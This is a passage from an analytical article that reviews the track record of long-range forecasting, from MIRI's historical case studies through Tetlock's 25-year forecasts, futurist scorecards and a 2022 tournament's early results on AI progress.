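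**China's one-child policy.** Chinese women had 5.9 children on average in 1970, 2.63 in 1980 and 1.63 by the time Sinick looked, so about three quarters of the fall came before the policy had had much time to work. Births might have kept falling without it. Sinick listed possible benefits, such as more money to invest in each child, alongside human rights violations and a shortage of women. He guessed that the policy had done net harm. MIRI concluded that even establishing whether the effect was good or bad would take many more hours of research.

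The Ford Foundation's funding of a think tank in India was potentially the best success story on the list. The economist Lant Pritchett had told GiveWell that the think tank seemed to achieve nothing for ten years, but that it influenced most of the people who steered India out of its 1991 financial crisis and so helped to produce trillions of dollars in gains. Sinick asked Pritchett for papers on the subject, but Pritchett had heard the story from people who were involved and knew of none. A researcher he suggested did not reply. Even if the story is true, it supports broad interventions more than targeted ones, because the think tank taught general economic ideas and was not founded to deal with the 1991 crisis.

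### Szilard's secret patent

The physicist Leo Szilard patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and had the patent kept secret. Sinick dismissed the case in an email, writing that anything that releases a huge amount of concentrated energy can obviously serve as a weapon, and that a Jewish refugee from the Nazis would obviously not want them to have it. Muehlhauser agreed that there was no need to study the case further.

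Two years later MIRI published a 72-page report on Szilard by Katja Grace, then a research assistant there. Her interviewees included the historian Alex Wellerstein, who told her that Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction had been far from obvious (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, 2014). A chain reaction needs a process that one neutron sets off and that releases more than one neutron. Nobody knew of such a process in 1934, and physicists discovered fission only in late 1938. Szilard was guessing that one existed, and he wanted to start looking in the wrong part of the periodic table. Wellerstein called him "half-crank and half-visionary" and saw no good reason, on the evidence of 1934, to think the idea would work.

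Sinick had therefore judged the forecast trivial when it was unlikely to come true. But the paragraph he was checking was also wrong. Wellerstein thought Szilard never expected a patent to stop the Germans and filed it to interest the British authorities in paying for research. According to MIRI's *New report*, which announced Grace's findings, it is unclear whether Szilard wanted to keep the technology secret or bring it to the army's attention, and the patent did neither.

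Grace also found that the 2013 study had missed Szilard's success in persuading many physicists in the United States, Britain and Denmark not to publish sensitive results after the discovery of fission. The effort largely collapsed when Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in France, refused to hold back a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. Several governments then started weapons programs. Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts had probably slowed the German project, though this may have mattered little because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons.

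Szilard's best-known action, the 1939 letter to President Roosevelt that he wrote with Albert Einstein, was also less important than it first appears. It led to a committee on uranium, but Wellerstein attributes the later acceleration of the American program to a 1941 British report and to Vannevar Bush, the science administrator who took control of the work after hearing the report's conclusions.

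On this account, Szilard had more effect in 1939 and 1940, when the bomb was about five years away and physicists knew how it might work, than with his 1934 patent. That fits P fairly well. But the early work may have helped in a way that P does not cover. Wellerstein said Szilard was better prepared than anyone to see what fission meant because he had been thinking about chain reactions for five years.

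### Asilomar and the comparison with AI

In 2013 Sinick read only the Wikipedia article on the Asilomar conference and the references it cited, and reported that he had nothing substantive to say. Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015) covers it in 67 pages and draws on four interviews, two of them with organizers.

In 1972, the biochemist Paul Berg joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to DNA from a common gut bacterium. He planned to put the result into living bacteria but called it off after a colleague objected. New methods soon made such experiments easy. In July 1974, a committee under Berg asked scientists to suspend some of them, and everyone complied. The Asilomar conference met in February 1975, ended the pause and proposed safety rules, which the main American funder of biology adopted. Regulators relaxed the rules over the years as the experiments turned out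 to be safe.

Grace chose her points of comparison after asking Alexander Berger of GiveWell what made AI safety work look unpromising to him. He named six features, and she wanted to know whether past efforts with the same features had succeeded. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) applies the same list to Szilard's patent, using her report.

| Feature | Szilard's patent | Asilomar |
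|---|---|---|
| New kind of problem | Fairly new | Partly; dangerous natural organisms were familiar |
| Leading scientists unconcerned | Yes, for at least five years | No; several led the effort |
| Complicated prediction | Yes | Yes |
| Response useful only against this problem | Mostly | Mostly, apart from better laboratory safety |
| Little feedback | Yes | Yes |
| Action 15 years or more ahead | Possibly; the bomb came after 11 | No |

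AI Impacts calls Szilard's patent "a reasonably good example" of the kind of effort it was looking for. The Asilomar conference, however, was not a case of long-range planning and should never have been on Sinick's list. David Baltimore, one of the organizers, told Grace that the participants spent little time on dangers more than five years off because they were busy with experiments that were already possible.

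It is also hard to call it a success at preventing harm, because there turned out to be almost no harm to prevent. Grace asked how well the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real, and her answer depends on the kind of danger. Suppose an organism escapes from a laboratory about once a month, and better procedures halve that rate. They would halve the harm if the organism causes stomach aches, but would only delay the disaster by about a month if a single escape would destroy civilization. One of the main precautions was also weaker than it looked, since the disabled bacteria that were supposed to die outside the laboratory were hardier than scientists believed.

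The conference did improve general laboratory safety, which had slipped as scientists from other fields rushed in. It also showed that informal pressure can work, since even companies followed rules that did not bind them. Grace was cautious about expecting the same elsewhere. The field was small and had little money at stake, and the astronomer Martin Rees suspected that a voluntary agreement would be harder to reach today. Several of the scientists also admitted that people tended to think only their own experiments were safe.

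Grace looked for earlier work that might have helped and found none aimed at this particular risk. Baltimore knew of nobody who had foreseen the new methods. The broader influences that had helped were a scientific culture shaped by the Vietnam War and the atom bomb, a growing literature on bioethics, and a conference on tumor viruses at the same place a year and a half earlier.

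## Scoring large collections of old forecasts

By 2016 Muehlhauser was at Open Philanthropy, investigating the track record of long-range forecasting to inform its long-term grants. The 2013 study had examined remembered cases one at a time, which leaves out forgotten failures. He now looked for collections in which every forecast could be scored, including the failures.

### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

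His first published example, in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), was a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener (not Norbert Wiener, who warned about automation). Kahn was a famous nuclear strategist who had turned to futurology. The book lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000.

Richard Albright had already scored the list in 2002 with a panel of eight experts. Each expert rated every forecast on a five-point scale: 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good one that had come true, 3 for "not yet", 4 for "just wrong" and 5 for "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% of them met that standard. Pervasive business use of computers was among the best-rated forecasts, and human hibernation lasting months or years was among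 the worst.

Ordinary correct predictions can easily fail under this rule. If seven experts give a forecast a 2 and the eighth gives it a 3, the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails, so the 45% figure may be a little low.

Kahn and Wiener did not make clear how many of their 100 forecasts they expected to come true. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion arguing "a great likelihood" of success by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. This could mean that they expected 90–95 of the innovations to happen, or that they considered 90–95 of them likely, with a probability of perhaps 65–90% each.

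Muehlhauser chose the first reading because of a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called these "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". An even-money bet has odds of 1:1, or a probability of 50%. A factor of five in either direction gives odds between 1:5 and 5:1, and these convert to probabilities as follows:

1/(1 + 5) = 16.67% and 5/(5 + 1) = 83.33%.

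If everything on the second list was less likely than everything on the first, each of the original 100 must have had a probability above 83.33%. Muehlhauser thought this supported the 90–95% reading, and he concluded that the authors were "hugely overconfident".

The last step is uncertain because "less likely" may compare the two lists as wholes, in which case some items on the first could be well below 83%. But the authors were overconfident on the milder reading too. If they agreed with only 90 of the estimates, gave each of those a 65% chance, and expected the other ten to fail, they would still have expected 58 or 59 successes, compared with the actual 45. For comparison, a review of laboratory studies that Muehlhauser cites found that untrained people who say they are 90% sure of an answer are right 70–80% of the time.

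Muehlhauser thought it was hard to tell whether 45% is a good result. Nobody had polled other experts in 1967 about the same 100 innovations, so nobody knows which ones seemed obvious then.

### The commissioned study

Three years later, in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser reported that he had not learned much more. He had found a few studies that scored large collections of old forecasts, but all had serious limitations. He had considered scoring some collections himself, but decided the results would not be worth the effort. Instead, he commissioned Fye and colleagues, who had checked old technology forecasts against what happened in a large 2013 study, to do the same for forecasts at least ten years ahead. He chose them because their methods were unusually open, with spreadsheets listing every source, every forecast and how they had evaluated it.

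The result was Mullins (2018). The researchers registered their plan in advance and aimed for at least 400 checkable forecasts. Muehlhauser picked the source documents after a quick skim. He wanted serious work from roughly 1965 to 2007, by authors who were trying to say what was likely and seemed to understand how hard that is. Because he selected documents for their seriousness and not for their later success, this sample avoids the main fault of the 2013 list.

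Unfortunately, Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In 1975 someone forecast which antennas three spacecraft communication stations would have in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so Mullins marked the forecast wrong by 13 years. In 1978 someone forecast that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would have jobs in 1990. The actual figure was close, at 58.5%, but Mullins marked the forecast wrong by about five years because the rate had already reached 55% in 1985.

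The method could also be too generous. One forecast was that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. Mullins gave many forecasts like this a timing error of zero and included them in a comparison with random guesses about dates, although they weren't claims about timing. Muehlhauser advised against drawing any major conclusion from the study. That seems right, because with errors in both directions nobody can tell whether the overall success rate is too high or too low.

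### Seven obstacles

Muehlhauser listed seven reasons why it is hard to learn from old forecasts. The first two, vague wording and missing data, make it hard to tell whether a forecast came true. These examples come from the documents that Mullins used:

| Made in | Forecast | Difficulty in scoring it |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Carbon dioxide will reach 380 parts per million by 2000 | None |
| 1977 | American cars will average 27–29 miles per gallon in 2000 | None |
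| 1964 | "Reliable weather forecasts" will be in use between 1972 and 1988 | How accurate is reliable? |
| 1964 | A central data store with "wide access" will operate between 1971 and 1991 | Access for thousands, millions or billions? |
| 1980 | 400 cities will have passed a million people in 2000 | The sources had no figures for exactly 2000 |

Three more obstacles make it hard to judge a forecaster's skill. One is that forecasters rarely gave probabilities. Without them, nobody can measure calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches results. Someone who is right half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence, but overconfident if they claimed 90%. Words like "likely" are too vague for this comparison. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the American military told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance". The man who wrote those words later said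 he had meant odds of 3 to 1 against.

Anyone can achieve good calibration by giving 50% to a series of coin flips, so a fair test also needs a baseline, meaning a simple method that answers the same questions, such as extending a trend, polling educated people or guessing at random. Old collections of forecasts seldom allow one, and Muehlhauser was not convinced by the random-guess baselines of Fye and Mullins. Forecasters also had little incentive to be accurate. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known long-range studies went back to check the forecasts.

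The remaining two obstacles make it harder to learn from a good score. First, unless researchers assign methods to forecasters at random, they can't easily tell which method caused the success. Second, old forecasts may differ from the ones a reader cares about. Open Philanthropy's staff, for example, wrote their forecasts quickly, often in imprecise terms, and often about things with no history to extrapolate from.

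All seven obstacles make it hard to know how good long-range forecasts are, but none is evidence that the forecasts are bad. Muehlhauser responded by having Open Philanthropy keep making long-range forecasts with probabilities attached and score them as they came due.

### Tetlock's experts and the passage of time

Muehlhauser found no adequate evidence, but the work of psychologist Philip Tetlock came closest. For *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock had asked experts questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. Random guessing would get one in three of those right, which provides a clear baseline.

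Tetlock has said that his experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". In the notes to the article on Open Philanthropy's site, Muehlhauser gave the scores for short-term forecasts (one or two years) and long-term ones (mostly three to five). The experts' calibration score rose from 0.023 to 0.026. This score is a squared error, so its square root gives the typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency, which grew from about 15 percentage points to 16. Their discrimination score, which measures how well forecasters distinguish things that will happen from things that won't, fell from 0.027 to 0.021. This means their short-term forecasts explained about 16% of the variation in outcomes and their long-term forecasts about 13%. Non-experts' calibration was better on the long-term forecasts, going from 0.024 to 0.020, and their discrimination fell only from 0.023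 to 0.021.

Muehlhauser had expected a larger drop. But the small drop is only mildly encouraging, because the figure was just 16% to begin with. Five years is also only half the minimum for a long-range forecast.

Muehlhauser also looked at the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's later forecasting tournament. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants did roughly no better than chance. The best performers, known as superforecasters, did much better than chance and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Muehlhauser thought this was at least compatible with their accuracy declining "fairly slowly" over longer periods.

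It is a weak basis for extrapolating to decades. Such curves also mix improvements in foresight with questions becoming easier. For example, whether an earthquake will strike before a certain date gets easier to predict as the date approaches, because less time remains in which one could strike, even if the forecaster has become no better at foreseeing earthquakes.

### The 25-year forecasts come due

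Tetlock had also collected some forecasts for 10 and 25 years ahead, the last of which came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), with funding from Open Philanthropy, and credited Muehlhauser with prodding them to do it.

In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters answered similar questions and also estimated which national borders would change. They spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues compared specialists in each subject with other well-educated forecasters. There were four nuclear specialists in 1988, and 11 nuclear and nine border specialists in 1997.

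The measure was the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The baseline gave every country the same probability, the frequency *p* with which the events later occurred, and its score is *p*(1 − *p*). Five of the 42 nuclear questions turned out positive within 25 years, so *p* is about 0.119 and the baseline scores 0.119 × 0.881, or about 0.10. This baseline is demanding because nobody could have known *p* in advance.

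| Subject | Years ahead | Baseline | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear specialists' 25-year forecasts had half the error of the baseline. On average, the specialists gave a probability of 72% to the countries that did declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. Specialist knowledge made no difference to forecasts about borders, where both groups had about a third less error than the baseline at 5 and 10 years but only about an eighth less at 25.

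This is real evidence that some people can foresee some things 25 years ahead, but the nuclear result depends on very few events. The five positive answers come from India, Pakistan and North Korea. India had tested a device in 1974, and the other two already had weapons programs. Tetlock and colleagues report a highly significant advantage for specialists across 126 combinations of country and period, but those combinations are far from independent, so the test overstates the strength of the result. The researchers also chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a chance, and they admit to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

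They also point out that one rare event can reverse the ranking, a weakness that matters more for anyone worried about catastrophes. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 5% to a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. None was used, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out in that decade, the specialists would have scored worse than the others, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the 10- and 25-year forecasts together.

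### Is the question too general?

Some readers of Muehlhauser's article thought his question had no general answer. Long-range forecasting is easy for some questions, such as whether the sun will exist in ten years, and impossible for others, such as how a coin will land then. A researcher can produce a high or low score just by choosing the questions, so it would be better to ask which questions are predictable, and by whom.

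The readers were right, as the difference between Tetlock's results for nuclear weapons and for borders illustrates. Muehlhauser recounts that Kahn began to address this in the 1960s by sorting the things that shape the future into six groups, from the relatively stable, such as climate and language, through the slowly changing, such as population, to the accidental and the incalculable. But a general score can still be useful if the questions resemble the ones people need to answer. Muehlhauser was asking on behalf of a grant-maker, and his seventh obstacle is much the same as his readers' complaint.

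### Asimov does fine, Kurzweil does badly

Two attempts in 2022 to score futurists' past forecasts reached nearly opposite conclusions. The first was *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* by Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. He wanted to know whether poor past forecasting was a reason to dismiss arguments about advanced AI, so he asked the research group Arb to score forecasts by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. They are famous for their stories, so the choice did not favor people who had become famous by being right. Arb used only their nonfiction and covered about a third of it.

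Arb also graded each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to support it). The table covers predictions at least 30 years ahead and leaves out ambiguous results. "Difficult" means a grade of 4 or 5.

| Writer | All: right / wrong | Share right | Difficult: right / wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 / 29 | 44% | 10 / 11 | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 / 148 | 47% | 14 / 10 | 58% |
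| Heinlein | 19 / 41 | 32% | 1 / 16 | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the surface. Karnofsky considered Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. He argued that Kahn and Wiener's 45% success rate showed they were too confident, but also that people can make interesting long-range predictions with a reasonable chance of being right.

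The programmer Dan Luu, in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022), checked Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor records. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7% of his predictions right, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon, the best of those Luu could score, 10%. Luu couldn't score several others because their predictions were too vague or mostly too far in the future. He blamed a shallow grasp of the subject, a failure to learn from mistakes and a habit of applying one big idea to everything, which is close to Tetlock's description of hedgehogs. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding "almost a half a year every year" to human life and would soon add more than a year. By Luu's figures, the actual annual gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

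Part of the disagreement comes from scoring different people. Luu's futurists were known for predicting bold, rapid change, while Clarke often predicted that progress would be unexciting. Differences in grading matter at least as much. An admirer gave Kurzweil 86% on a list of predictions on Wikipedia, while Luu gave him 7% on the same list. Luu scored predictions strictly as written. The programmer Steve Yegge got 4.5 out of 9 this way, but Luu would have given him 7 or 8 for being right about the general direction. Arb could be strict too. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than in fifty years, and people reached space in 1961. After Karnofsky posted his results on LessWrong, a reader objected that Arb had marked Heinlein's prediction wrong.

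Neither Karnofsky nor Luu had a baseline, so Karnofsky can't show that 45% is fine, and Luu can't show that 7% is worse than anyone else would have done with equally bold predictions. Arb's difficulty grades are a partial substitute, but they are guesses made decades later about what seemed obvious at the time. Luu's evidence that deep knowledge of a subject helps is even weaker. He admits he picked his successful forecasters from memory. One of them, Yegge, was mostly looking only five to ten years ahead. Another, the economist Bryan Caplan, had won all 23 of his settled bets, mainly by taking the safe side against people with unrealistic opinions.

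### A first check on forecasts about AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The institute avoided several of Muehlhauser's obstacles by asking for probabilities, rewarding accuracy and planning to check the answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

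Both groups underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that an AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across that result and three tests of language models, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. These shouldn't count as four independent failures, because the same rapid progress lay behind all of them. The forecasters weren't cautious about technology in general, since they expected devices that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much in 2024 as they actually captured.

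Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individually, they failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was no evidence that the median beat the trend rule.

Participants' accuracy on these short-term questions had almost no correlation with how much risk they saw by 2100, so the results don't yet help the many people who would like to use them to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust. The resolved questions looked less than three years ahead, and a forecaster can misjudge the speed of AI over that period and still be right about where it leads in fifty years, or the reverse. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, when the forecasts will be eight years old.
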